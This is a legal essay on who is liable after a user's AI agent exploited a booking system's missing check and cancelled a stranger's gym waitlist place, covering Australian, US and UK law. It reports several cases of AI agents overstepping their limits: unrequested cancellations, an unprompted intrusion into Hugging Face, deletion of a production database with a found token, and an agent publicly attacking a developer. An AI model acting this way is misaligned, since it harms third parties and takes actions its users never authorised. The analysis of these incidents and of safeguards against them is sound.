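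The booking system's other commands are good evidence of that limit. According to The Next Web, the system returned "403 Forbidden", the web's standard refusal code, when the agent tried to book a class or join a waitlist for another user. The company is very unlikely to have wanted to let strangers cancel one another's places but not book for one another.

The agent's earlier discovery that it could book classes beyond the gym's date limit is a harder case. Bird was entitled to book classes for himself, and the flaw only let him book them too early. A court could treat the date limit as a boundary on his permission, as in *Murdoch*, or as a house rule that the gym could enforce by cancelling the booking. Under section 476.2, access or modification is not unauthorised "merely because" the person has an ulterior purpose, so Bird would have committed no computer offence if he had cancelled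 his own place to annoy the instructor.

The missing check is more relevant to section 478.1. The Code defines restricted data as data held in a computer to which an "access control system" restricts access. Bird's lawyer could argue that no such system restricted which members could cancel waitlist entries. The prosecutor could answer that a login kept the public from reaching the entries, and that the definition concerns access to the data, not the safeguards on each command. A summary by the Parliament of Australia puts the offence under the heading "Hacking password protected data", which fits the prosecutor's reading, but the heading appears in a committee's appendix and is not law.

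The prosecutor has the stronger argument, but a court could reasonably disagree. The issue does not arise under section 477.2, which covers any data held in a computer, whether or not the data is restricted.

### The American statute after Van Buren

The "nothing was hacked" reply is more likely to succeed in the United States. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization" or "exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information.

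The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken about $5,000 to look up a licence plate in a police database. His department's policy forbade the search, but his login gave him access to the database. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded authorised access. Someone does so only by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases, and not by misusing information from parts they may enter.

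The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry, but in a footnote it left open what counts as a gate. If only technical barriers count, the gate was up, because any member's login could cancel any place. If contracts and policies also count, the gym's terms could have lowered it. An Australian court would not have to choose between these views, because entitlement under section 476.2 does not depend on a technical barrier.

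An earlier case shows how a missing barrier can help an American defendant. Andrew Auernheimer and a partner used a program to collect about 114,000 email addresses of iPad owners from an AT&T server, which returned an address to anybody who sent a matching device number. A jury convicted Auernheimer, but in 2014 an appeals court threw out the conviction because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state. The court added in a footnote that prosecutors had not shown that the program breached a password gate or other code-based barrier.

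*Van Buren* concerned obtaining information, but the gym member lost a waitlist place because the agent deleted information. Another part of the CFAA fits deletion better because it applies to a person who knowingly transmits a command and as a result "intentionally causes damage without authorization". Damage includes harm to the integrity or availability of data. A deleted waitlist entry could qualify, but the prosecutor would have to prove that a human intended to delete it.

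### Amazon v Perplexity

The main American case on AI agents and computer misuse concerns Comet, a web browser that the AI company Perplexity released in 2025. Comet includes an optional agent, the Assistant, which can find and buy goods on Amazon through the customer's account, with the customer's permission but not Amazon's. The case therefore raised the question, absent from the gym case, of whose permission counts when a user invites an agent into an account on somebody else's computers.

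Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in Amazon's store. In a cease-and-desist letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity had agreed to keep its agents out until the two companies reached terms, then reversed its position. Amazon had put up a technical barrier on 19 August. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a new version of Comet that Amazon says was designed to evade it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Much of the dispute was about the user-agent string, the text a browser uses to identify itself to a website. Perplexity chose not to use one that would have shown Amazon when the Assistant was active.

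Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California statute. It also asked for a preliminary injunction to keep the agent out during the case. It had a useful precedent in *Facebook v Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a site that gathered a person's social media contacts in one place, and it kept sending messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. As Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains, the court held that a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords.

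Judge Maxine Chesney granted the injunction in March 2026, finding strong evidence that Comet entered accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's. She also ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained that way, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The injunction never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it while considering Perplexity's appeal, Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

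On 4 August, six days before the gym story broke, three Ninth Circuit judges set the injunction aside. Smith (2026) wrote for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that Perplexity had probably not "accessed" Amazon's computers. The Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. Only the browser, on the user's own machine, communicates with Amazon. The judges took the clearest description of this arrangement from *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group had filed in support of Perplexity.

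The Assistant could not be the one accessing Amazon under the CFAA either. The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and Smith read "whoever" as meaning a person. The Assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it was the user who accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

Smith found support in the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Amazon's reading could have made ordinary customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity to enter without permission. The judges decided the appeal on the question of access, so they did not decide whether Amazon's ban had made the access unauthorised. They also limited the ruling to the evidence before them. Perplexity might still be liable in tort, and a company with more control over its agent might count as accessing a site.

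McCarthy (2026) points out in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the ruling distinguished *Power Ventures* without overturning it. In comments on the same post, the law professor Eric Goldman worried that a software provider will now become the legally relevant actor if it crosses a line that is still unclear. He also asked where the decision leaves users, since Amazon might try to sue them instead.

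Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that the decision weakened website owners' ability to set the terms on which agents may enter their systems, according to a summary by MLex (2026). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) describes the filing as relying more on contract law than on hacking law. The accusation could still affect the hacking claims, because the August ruling depended on the judges' understanding of how Comet works. That ruling concerned only the injunction, so the lawsuit continued.

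Anthropic's role in the gym case was similar to Perplexity's. OpenClaw sent the commands from Bird's side, and Claude, running on Anthropic's servers, supplied the instructions. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, Bird accessed the booking system, not Anthropic. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) makes the same point in its full headline, which tells readers that their agent cannot violate hacking law but they might. However, a user must act intentionally to violate that law, and Bird had not asked for a cancellation, whereas Perplexity's customers had asked for the shopping that Amazon objected to.

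### What the user had in mind

Under the Criminal Code, people intend a result if they mean to bring it about or are aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. They know a fact if they are aware of it. Recklessness also requires awareness of the risk, so carelessly failing to think of it is not recklessness.

A prosecutor could not rely on recklessness alone under section 477.2. Recklessness is enough for the impairment, but the defendant must actually know that the modification is unauthorised. According to The Next Web, Hayden Delaney told the ABC that existing law could reach a person who acted recklessly, which may be true of Australian law in general. Small changes to Bird's request would make a large difference to whether he knew the modification was unauthorised.

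If he had said only "book the class", he would not be guilty. He would have intended a booking and perhaps not thought about other members at all. As a head of AI, he may have been aware that agents sometimes overstep, but that general awareness is not knowledge that this agent would make an unauthorised change.

Techdirt mentions Robert Morris, who was guilty under the CFAA after he released a program in 1988 that spread across the early internet and accidentally disabled many of its computers. Morris did not intend the damage, but he had written the program to get into other people's computers. His case therefore differs from that of a person who asks for a gym class and intends neither the access nor the damage.

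Florian Roth argues that Bird invited the breach by asking the agent something close to "Can you move me to the top?" Since the gym offered no legitimate way to jump the queue, any method the agent found was likely to be illegitimate. Roth could add that Bird had just learned that the agent had found a way around the booking limit, so he had reason to suspect it would look for flaws again.

Roth's argument fails if the cancellation came before Bird's question, which is how The Next Web understands the ABC's report, because the guilty state of mind has to exist at the time of the conduct. If the question came first, the argument is stronger but probably still fails. Bird asked what was possible, and he could have expected the agent to describe a method and wait for his answer. Roth may have shown that Bird should have seen a risk, or even that he did see one, but neither is the same as knowing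 that the agent would make an unauthorised change.

A prosecutor might argue that Bird deliberately avoided finding out. In *Pereira v DPP* (1988), the High Court held that a jury may infer knowledge from suspicious circumstances and a failure to ask about them, but that failing to ask is not itself knowledge. Bird did ask a question, so the evidence of a failure to ask would be weak.

Suppose the agent had reported the flaw without testing it, and explained that it could cancel the first person's place because the system made no check. If Bird had answered "do it", he would have intended the cancellation, knowing that the place belonged to someone else and that only a mistake in the software made the cancellation possible. A jury could easily conclude that he knew he had no right to do it and was at least reckless about spoiling the waitlist. The fact that software sent the command would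 not help him. His answer might be weaker evidence of what he knew if the agent had said only "I can move you up, shall I?", since he could then have believed it had found a proper way.

The hardest variant is where Bird lets the agent continue after it has reported the flaw. His new knowledge could make him guilty of later cancellations, but not of the one that had already happened. If the agent had told him it would remove the other two members ahead of him, and he had told it to carry on, his position would have been much the same as if he had said "do it".

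If he had put down his phone, his lawyer would say he did nothing, and doing nothing is rarely a crime under the Code. The defendant raised a similar defence in the English case *Fagan v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1969). Fagan drove onto a policeman's foot, perhaps by accident, and then left the car there when told to move. The court treated the driving and the staying as one continuing act, which became an assault once Fagan knew about the foot and decided to stay. A prosecutor could likewise describe starting the agent and letting it run as one continuing act.

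Recklessness might matter more in this variant. Bird would know that any further cancellation was unauthorised but might be unsure whether the agent would make one. Section 478.1 would not apply, because it requires an intention to cause the modification. Section 477.2 does not expressly require intention, and under the Code's default rule recklessness is enough for a result. A prosecutor could therefore argue that Bird was guilty if he took a substantial risk of another cancellation, knowing that it would be unauthorised. His lawyer would reply that nobody can know that a modification is unauthorised without knowing that there will be one. The section's wording allows both arguments. In reality, Bird told the agent to reverse the change, so he is unlikely to be guilty on either reading.

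### An unauthorised act with no guilty mind

On Bird's account, the cancellation was unauthorised and probably nobody committed an offence. The agent's output described the missing check and reported taking advantage of it, as a guilty human might have done. But Claude is not a person who can commit a crime, and the human involved learned of the cancellation too late to have committed one.

The Code's rule for people who commit crimes through others doesn't cover Bird's use of software, because it applies to someone who procures the conduct of "another person". Even if it did, he would need the guilty state of mind himself. A company can be treated as having that state of mind if its board or a senior manager authorised the offence, or if its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated it. No public information suggests that anyone at Anthropic authorised or tolerated the deletion of gym members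 from waitlists.

The same gap appeared on a larger scale in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Nobody had told them to attack it. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) says that the CFAA would ordinarily prohibit a human from doing this, but that it is unclear whether it applies when no individual directed the intrusion. Techdirt reports a general consensus that OpenAI probably did not violate the CFAA, partly because no human had decided to break in.

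British law has a similar gap. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intention to secure unauthorised access, and Mishcon de Reya doubts that the Act clearly covers a company that was negligent or reckless in containing its system. Section 3 mentions recklessness, but only about whether the act will cause impairment. The defendant must still know that the act is unauthorised, as in Australia.

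A legislature could fill the gap by making it an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system capable of serious cyber harm. Mishcon de Reya raises the possibility without endorsing it. Such an offence makes some sense for a laboratory that trains an agent to exploit software flaws and then fails to contain it, but it would be harsh on a gym member. The knowledge requirement is sensible because people constantly change data on other people's computers and sometimes turn out to have had no right to. Smith raised a similar concern about criminalising the everyday activity of Amazon's customers.

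Mishcon de Reya expects the next organisation in OpenAI's position to find it harder to plead ignorance. OpenClaw users who have read about the gym case will also find it harder. Publicity helps prove that a user knew of the risk, but it will not prove that the user knew of a particular cancellation.

### Suing under the computer misuse statutes

Jeannie Paterson, a law professor, considers the law on civil liability clear. She said that she would be responsible for foreseeable harm caused by her AI agent, even if she had not intended the harm (Amprazis 2026, *Τελικά ποιος είναι υπεύθυνος για παράνομες πράξεις*). A claimant in Australia would have to base a civil claim on something other than the computer offences, because Part 10.7 gives victims no right to sue.

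The CFAA does allow a civil claim, but the claimant has to prove a violation of the same criminal provisions. The lower civil standard of proof helps the claimant if the evidence of what Bird knew is finely balanced, but not if everyone accepts that he knew nothing until after the cancellation.

For most claims, the CFAA also requires losses of at least $5,000 within a year. In Chesney's view, Amazon met this requirement by showing how many hours its employees had spent detecting and blocking Comet. A booking service that paid engineers to investigate the cancellation and repair the API might reach the same figure. The removed member lost a place in a queue, which would be worth far less than $5,000. California's statute has no such minimum, but it gives the right to sue to the owner or lessee of the computer or data, which again favours the booking service.

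Website owners may have a stronger claim under their own terms of use, because a breach of contract usually requires no guilty state of mind. Smith noted that the August ruling left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms with customers. Amazon has already begun to do so. Constantin reports that when Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, in September, shoppers saw a message that access by an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". A gym could add a similar condition to its membership agreement and enforce it against Bird without proving that he knew what his agent was doing.

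## What the removed member lost and can claim

The removed member had no contract with Bird and cannot sue under Australia's computer offences, so a claim against him would have to be in tort. Most torts require the claimant to have suffered a kind of damage that courts compensate. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may be fined, but no pedestrian can sue. Likewise, even if Bird was careless, the member has no negligence claim unless his carelessness caused damage that courts compensate.

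The member lost first place on a waitlist, and with it a chance to attend one class. They may also have lost a fee if the gym charged for joining the waitlist, though no account mentions one. If they noticed the removal, they were presumably somewhat annoyed.

The member suffered no injury or property damage. Mallesons mentions only those harms and death when it discusses negligence by organisations that use AI agents, and product liability has a similar limit. The member did not own the waitlist entry, which was a record on the booking service's computers. The fee and the value of the class are financial losses. The annoyance carries little weight in negligence, since in Victoria a claimant with purely mental harm must generally show a recognised psychiatric illness. Contract law sometimes compensates people for disappointment over something they bought for pleasure, but that claim would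 be against the gym.

### Pure economic loss

Financial loss that does not follow from injury or property damage is called pure economic loss. Claimants generally cannot recover it in negligence, even if the defendant was careless and could have foreseen it. The High Court of Australia restated this rule in *Mallonland Pty Ltd v Advanta Seeds Pty Ltd* (2024) and gave two policy reasons for it.

One reason to limit claims for purely financial loss is that liability could become enormous. A careless driver who blocks a busy bridge may make thousands of people miss shifts, flights and meetings, and no driver could compensate them all. The other reason is that people legitimately cost each other money all the time. A gym member who books the last place in a class does nothing wrong by depriving the next person of it.

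The same court had allowed an exception in *Perre v Apand Pty Ltd* (1999). Apand, a large company in the potato crisp industry, supplied diseased seed potatoes to a farm in South Australia. The disease never reached the Perre family's land nearby, but Western Australia banned potatoes grown within 20 kilometres of any outbreak in the previous five years. The Perres, who had sold 79 per cent of their 1992 crop in Western Australia, lost that market. All seven judges agreed that Apand owed a duty of care to at least one of the Perre businesses.

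Justice Michael McHugh stressed that the Perres were vulnerable, and later cases have often depended on this point. Claimants are vulnerable if they could not have protected themselves, either by avoiding the loss or by making the defendant bear it, for example through a contract. The Perres had no say in what a neighbour planted.

Later claimants have found vulnerability hard to prove. In *Woolcock Street Investments v CDG* (2004), the buyer of a warehouse complex with inadequate foundations could not sue the engineers, because it had not shown that it was unable to negotiate protection before buying. In *Mallonland*, farmers planted sorghum seed contaminated with a weed that the producer had carelessly failed to remove. They lost because the bags carried a warning about impurities and they could have decided not to plant the seed.

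The removed member was more vulnerable than either of these claimants. Gym members cannot inspect the booking software or negotiate with a stranger whose agent is about to exploit it. Bird also faced no risk of enormous liability, since only three people were ahead of him on the waitlist. A duty not to cancel their places would not have restricted any legitimate freedom of his.

It is harder to show that Bird knew enough. Apand acknowledged the danger to growers within 20 kilometres in its internal communications, but Bird says he didn't know his agent could cancel other people's places until it had done so. McHugh called knowledge "virtually a prerequisite" of a duty to avoid pure economic loss. He treated what a defendant ought to have known as knowledge too, so Bird's expertise in AI might count against him.

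The member would also need a similar precedent, because Australian judges extend these duties by analogy with earlier cases. Claimants have succeeded after losing, for example, an export market, an inheritance or the right to sue over an injury. Justice James Edelman, who wrote separately in *Mallonland*, thought that courts should confine such duties "as narrowly as possible" until someone challenges the cases behind them. A court is therefore unlikely to recognise a new duty over the loss of a fitness class.

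The member might have no claim even if Bird had told the agent to go ahead. Edelman noted that the common law imposes no general duty to avoid deliberately causing pure economic loss. In *Northern Territory v Mengel* (1995), the High Court abandoned a rule that had let people sue for harm that inevitably followed from a deliberate unlawful act. Bird could therefore have committed a computer offence without owing the member any compensation in tort. The other judges in *Mallonland*, however, said that recklessness may help to establish a duty of care, so the instruction would at least have improved the member's case.

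American courts are often stricter. Edelman cited an example from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law, in which a ship carelessly damages a bridge. A railway company with only a contractual right to use the bridge cannot recover the cost of rerouting its trains. Australia's High Court reached the opposite result on similar facts in 1976, when it let Caltex sue for the cost of alternative transport after a dredge broke a pipeline that Caltex used but did not own.

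The American version of this restriction is the economic loss rule. California's Supreme Court applied it in 2019 to deny recovery to businesses near Los Angeles that lost customers when a gas leak drove thousands of residents from their homes. A gym member who lost a waitlist place probably could not recover either.

### Loss of a chance

If a court did find that Bird owed the member a duty of care, it would have to value the member's chance of getting into the class, because the member did not yet have a place. The usual method is to multiply the value of the benefit by the probability of getting it. If the class was worth A$30 and the first person on the waitlist had a 60 per cent chance of getting in, the waitlist place was worth 0.6 × A$30 = A$18.

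The classic example of damages for a lost chance is the English case *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911). Eva Chaplin was one of 50 finalists competing for 12 theatre jobs, and the organiser failed to give her a reasonable opportunity to attend the final selection. She kept the £100 a jury had awarded her, although nobody could know whether she would have won. Australia's High Court took a similar approach to a lost business deal in *Sellars v Adelaide Petroleum* (1994). The claimant must first prove that the defendant probably caused the loss of a chance that had some value. The court then adjusts the damages for the likelihood that the chance would have succeeded.

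The figure of A$18 is right only if the member had already paid for the class, perhaps through an unlimited membership, and the member's chance fell to zero. If the gym charged A$30 only to those who attended, the member kept the money and lost only whatever the class was worth above its price. If the member had rejoined at the back with a 10 per cent chance, the loss would have been half the value of the class, or A$15.

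A court might not need to estimate the odds, because the class has already taken place and courts generally do not guess at probabilities when they can find out what happened. The booking service's records should show whether anyone dropped out. If someone did, the member would have been next in line and probably lost a whole class, worth A$30, but if nobody did, the member lost nothing.

The loss would be purely economic however a court valued the chance, so the member would still need to establish a duty of care. Chaplin did not have to establish one because she had a contract with the organiser.

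### Claims that need little or no loss

Some torts protect a right directly, so a claimant can win without showing financial harm. One candidate is trespass to goods, which is direct interference with goods in another person's possession. If Bird had snatched a paper ticket from the member's hand, the member could have sued without proving what the ticket was worth.

The waitlist entry was a record in an electronic database. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), the English Court of Appeal held that nobody can possess such a database the way people possess physical goods. An Australian court could disagree, or could treat the command as interference with the computer that held the data. But the member did not possess that computer, so that claim would belong to the booking service or whoever ran its servers.

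The other candidate is Australia's new tort of serious invasion of privacy, which took effect on 10 June 2025. The law firm Lander & Rogers notes that claimants do not have to prove damage, and a court can compensate them for emotional distress alone. According to Law Handbook SA's *Statutory tort for serious invasions of privacy*, the defendant must have intruded on the claimant's seclusion or misused their information. The claimant must also show that:

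- a person in their position would reasonably have expected privacy;
- the invasion was intentional or reckless;
- it was serious; and
- the public interest in their privacy outweighs any competing public interest.

The member could argue that their information was misused. *Is the new tort for serious invasion of privacy relevant to Government?* (McNamara and McPherson, 2026) explains that misuse includes collecting, using or disclosing information about an individual. The agent obtained the member's account identifier and gave it to Bird.

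The claim would probably fail for lack of recklessness, which has the same meaning here as in the Criminal Code. Knowing in general that agents sometimes overstep is unlikely to be enough.

The member would also have difficulty showing that the invasion was serious. McNamara and McPherson explain that a court may consider how much offence, distress or harm to dignity the invasion was likely to cause an ordinary person, whether the defendant should have expected this, and whether malice motivated an intentional invasion. A string of letters and digits on a fitness class waitlist is unlikely to distress anybody, though one on a waitlist for an addiction support group might.

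The first published judgment on the tort involved much worse conduct than the gym case. Thomsons' *Privacy law in action* describes a New South Wales case from October 2025 about an alleged "campaign of extortion" and wedding photos published online. The judge granted an urgent injunction, not damages. Leder and Ferrali, of the law firm Wotton Kearney, point out that courts have yet to settle what counts as misuse or when an invasion is serious. The member therefore has some room to argue, but would still have to prove that Bird acted intentionally or recklessly.

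### The same flaw in other booking systems

The removed member's claim is weak partly because the loss was so small. If the same agent had found the same missing check in another booking system, where the loss was greater, the victim might have had a much better claim.

Suppose the agent cancels a stranger's airline ticket so that its user can have the seat. The stranger spends A$900 on a later flight and A$200 on a hotel. The stranger can easily prove this loss with receipts and doesn't need to multiply it by a probability, but it is still purely economic. The stranger's advantage over the gym member is a contractual right to travel.

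In *Perre*, Justice Mary Gaudron would have recognised a duty of care where people ought to know that their acts may impair someone else's legal rights, and that person cannot protect those rights. A confirmed ticket gives its holder such a right, but a waitlist place probably doesn't, unless the gym had promised to fill places in order. Gaudron's approach did not become the general test, so the passenger would be wiser to claim against the airline, because a stranger's unauthorised command does not release it from its contract.

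Suppose the agent cancels a patient's appointment with a heart specialist, and the patient has a heart attack while waiting for another appointment. The special restrictions on pure economic loss would not apply, because the patient has suffered a physical injury. A court would be much more willing to find a duty of care, and the patient could claim for lost earnings and medical costs as well as for the injury. A patient who waited longer without getting worse would be in much the same position as the gym member.

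The injured patient would still have to prove that the cancellation caused the heart attack. Losing a chance to avoid it would not be enough, because the High Court refused in *Tabet v Gett* (2010) to award damages for the loss of a chance of a better medical outcome. If the injury cost the patient A$500,000, the patient could recover the full amount if there was a 60 per cent probability that the original appointment would have prevented it, but nothing if the probability was 40 per cent. A business that lost a 40 per cent chance of a A$500,000 profit could recover A$200,000 in some kinds of claim.

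In a third case, a building company tells its agent to help it win a council contract, and the agent withdraws a rival's bid. The rival finds out after the deadline. If the rival was one of four equally strong bidders and would have made A$200,000 profit from the contract, its lost chance was worth A$50,000. *Sellars* treats losing that kind of chance as a real loss.

The rival may also be able to claim without relying on negligence law. According to The Next Web, Delaney told the ABC that liability depends partly on whether the conduct happened in trade or commerce. The Australian Consumer Law prohibits misleading or deceptive conduct in trade or commerce, and a victim can recover economic loss without proving carelessness or intention. The rival could argue that the agent's command misled the council into thinking the rival had withdrawn its bid. A court would have to decide whether a command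 can mislead anyone if only a computer processes it. The gym member could not make this claim against Bird, because he was booking a class for himself, not acting in trade or commerce.

### Whether the member could realistically sue

Even a good claim for A$18 would not be worth bringing. When Jake Moffatt sued Air Canada, the fees came to C$125, even in a tribunal designed to be cheap. The Magistrates' Court of Victoria, where a small claim against Bird would normally start, also charges far more than A$18 to file. A successful claimant can usually recover the filing fee, but not the time spent preparing the case. If Bird disputed what had happened, the member might also have to pay an expert far more than the price of the class to explain the agent's logs.

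The member may not know there is anything to claim, because nobody appears to have contacted them. The booking service could presumably match the account identifier to a name within minutes. The Next Web printed the identifier in full, but the member is unlikely to recognise it, because gym apps rarely show users their identifiers. The member could still ask the gym for a record of their bookings and cancellations.

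The member would have limited time to sue. According to Lander & Rogers, a privacy claim must start within one year of the claimant learning of the invasion or three years of the invasion itself, whichever comes first. The member would have until August 2027 if they recognised the incident from the ABC's story in August 2026, or until about April 2029 if they never heard of it. The usual limit in Victoria for a negligence claim over purely financial loss is six years, which would end in about April 2032.

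## When the user is at fault

Even if a court accepted that the lost waitlist place was a recoverable loss, the removed member would still have to prove that Bird was careless. Under Victoria's Wrongs Act 1958, failing to take a precaution is negligent only if:

- the person knew or ought to have known of the risk;
- the risk was "not insignificant"; and
- a reasonable person in the same position would have taken the precaution.

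The claimant must also show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and that the carelessness caused the harm.

People can owe a duty to strangers. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), Lord Atkin described it as a duty to those "so closely and directly affected" by our acts that we ought to have them in mind. A man who asks to move up a queue ought to have the people ahead of him in mind. But because the removed member's loss was purely economic, a court would probably find no duty, and so might never have to decide whether Bird was careless. A user whose agent did more damage would face the same questions about what they knew and what they should have done.

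### What users could have known in April 2026

A court has to judge Bird by what a reasonable person would have known before the cancellation. Australia's official advice is of limited use here because the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued it on 11 August, in response to the gym case, so Bird could not have read it. The agency advises individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks, limit their access, and have a human approve their actions, particularly where the agent may deal with third-party services or other users.

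The agency's earlier guidance also came too late. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), written with agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, describes agents that reach a goal through loopholes their developers did not anticipate. The Directorate published it for governments and large organisations on 1 May, a day after the latest date suggested for the gym incident, 30 April in the AI Incident Database's *Andrew Bird* entry. The guidance is still some evidence of what was known in April, because agencies from five countries would have needed time to agree on a long document. Specialists clearly knew of the risk by then, but a typical gym member might not have.

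A user who followed the news would have seen other warnings. PPC Land reported that the Dutch data protection authority formally warned against OpenClaw on 12 February, citing data breaches and account takeovers. Fortune (2026) reported the same day that people could give OpenClaw more authority than they realised. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026) reported that by the end of that month the program had uncontrollably deleted a user's emails. In March, Krebs on Security described hundreds of exposed OpenClaw servers from which an intruder could read months of private messages.

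Bird's lawyer would point out that these warnings mostly concerned harm to the user. In *Chapman v Hearse* (1961), the High Court held that a defendant needs to foresee only the general kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. So the result depends on how broadly a judge describes the kind of harm. Users had plenty of warning that an agent might delete something it shouldn't, but much less warning that it might delete a stranger's record on a company's computers.

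Users had some warning that agents could harm strangers. Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's news site, reported that agents had already made headlines for writing hit pieces about people online. In February, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a popular charting library, rejected an agent's code and then found that the agent had published a blog post attacking him.

An ordinary user has a better defence because people expect booking software to stop them from cancelling other people's places. Bird could add that he expected a model from a leading laboratory to refuse. Both expectations were reasonable until the agent reported that it could book past the gym's date limit. From then on, Bird knew that the gym's software had at least one flaw and that his agent could find such flaws. If he asked about the waitlist after that report and before the cancellation, a court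 could well find that he should have known of the risk. If the cancellation came first, the case against him is much weaker.

People who use agents after the August notice will have less excuse, because the notice is for individuals and families as well as businesses and describes almost exactly what went wrong in the gym booking case.

### Whether an AI expert must be more careful

Inexperience does not lower the standard of care. In *Imbree v McNeilly* (2008), the High Court held an unlicensed 16-year-old driver to the standard of a reasonable driver. Someone who installed OpenClaw yesterday could not defend a careless set-up by saying they were new to it.

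The Wrongs Act sets a higher standard for people who hold themselves out as having a particular skill, as a surgeon does to a patient. Bird offered the removed member no service, so this rule probably doesn't apply to him. An English court took a similar approach to private work in *Wells v Cooper* (1958), where it judged a householder who had fitted his own door handle by the standard of a competent amateur carpenter, not a professional.

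Bird's job could still count against him because the Act covers risks that the defendant actually knew about. According to Men's Fitness, he had been experimenting with OpenClaw. As a head of AI, he would find it hard to claim that he had never heard of agents exceeding their instructions. The claimant would also quote the post in which he called generous permissions a trade-off worth making, but he wrote it after the cancellation, so it is weak evidence of what he thought beforehand.

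### The choices a user controls

To decide whether a reasonable person would have taken a precaution, a court considers how likely and how serious the harm was, how burdensome the precaution would have been, and how useful the activity was. Suppose that one booking task in 1,000 ends with the agent cancelling a stranger's place. If each stranger loses A$18, the average harm is less than two cents per task, and a minute spent supervising each task would be worth more than the harm it prevented. If the bookings are medical appointments and one wrongful cancellation in ten leads to a A$500,000 injury, the average harm is A$50 per task. Australian courts would expect much more care with the appointments, although they do not decide negligence by calculation.

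Limiting the agent's access would have helped little in the gym case. Booking a class is a very low-risk task, and the agent needed Bird's gym login to do it. Gyms are unlikely to offer a login that can book but not cancel.

Access matters more when an agent can find credentials that its user never meant to give it. *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (Ticong, 2026) reports that a programming agent running Claude Opus 4.6 found an access token in an unrelated file, then deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company whose software is relied on by rental businesses. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (OECD, 2026) records a 30-hour outage. The reports appeared in the last days of April, probably after the gym incident, so they are better evidence of how the model behaved than of what Bird should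 have known. A user can reduce this risk by running the agent on a separate computer that holds no other passwords.

**The wording of the task.** In TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class*, Graham Barlow writes that he decided to add a safeguard to all his prompts after reading about the gym case. It tells the agent to work "using only the normal options available to an ordinary user" and forbids it to get around restrictions, exploit flaws, change another person's booking or do anything irreversible without asking first.

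This instruction is sensible and very easy to reuse. The ban on changing another person's booking covers what happened at the gym, even if the agent regarded the cancellation as a test. The part about irreversible actions is less reliable, because the agent seems not to have known that the cancellation was irreversible until it tried to undo it.

Barlow admits that an extra sentence will not solve the wider problem. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends explicit "do-not-do" rules but warns that agents may bypass their instructions to achieve an objective. An agent can also lose an instruction. *OpenClaw*, by Galileo, which sells AI monitoring tools, describes a user who told her agent not to act until she approved. When the conversation grew too long for the model to process, the system summarised it and left out her instruction. This is less likely in a short task such as booking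 a class.

In court, Barlow's sentence would help show that the user took care and never authorised the cancellation. It would also show that the user had thought of the risk. If the agent could easily have done serious harm, a judge might ask why a user who foresaw the risk relied on a request to the model.

A stronger safeguard is for the agent software to hold back certain commands, such as irreversible ones, until the user approves them. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. Otherwise the safeguard fails whenever the agent misjudges an action, as the gym booking agent did when it tested a cancellation on a real person. Men's Fitness suggests requiring approval before an agent cancels, buys, sends, deletes or changes anything that affects someone else.

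Bird would have found it easy to approve or refuse the removal, since he approved the email to the booking company over WhatsApp in three words. But a user who has said yes to fifty harmless requests may not read the next one. A request that identified the removed member only by a string of letters and digits might not have alarmed Bird even if he had read it.

**Reading reports and stopping the agent.** The agent's report about the date limit gave Bird a chance to tell it to stay within the gym's rules. If the report came before the cancellation, his failure to do so is the best evidence that he was careless. A user who never reads an agent's messages should be no better off than one who does, because the Act covers what people ought to have known.

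In the gym case, a single command did the damage, so it would have been too late to stop the agent. Even when there is time, stopping an agent may be difficult. *OpenClaw*, by Thailand's computer emergency team ThaiCERT, mentions a Meta employee working on AI security who could not stop the program from deleting many emails, apparently in the incident that Galileo describes. Anyone who instructs an agent by phone should make sure they can also shut it down by phone.

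### Whether more care would have prevented the cancellation

The removed member would also have to prove that the missing precaution would probably have prevented the harm. This is fairly easy to prove if the precaution was an approval step. Bird tried to reverse the cancellation as soon as he learned of it, so he would probably have refused if the agent had clearly asked first.

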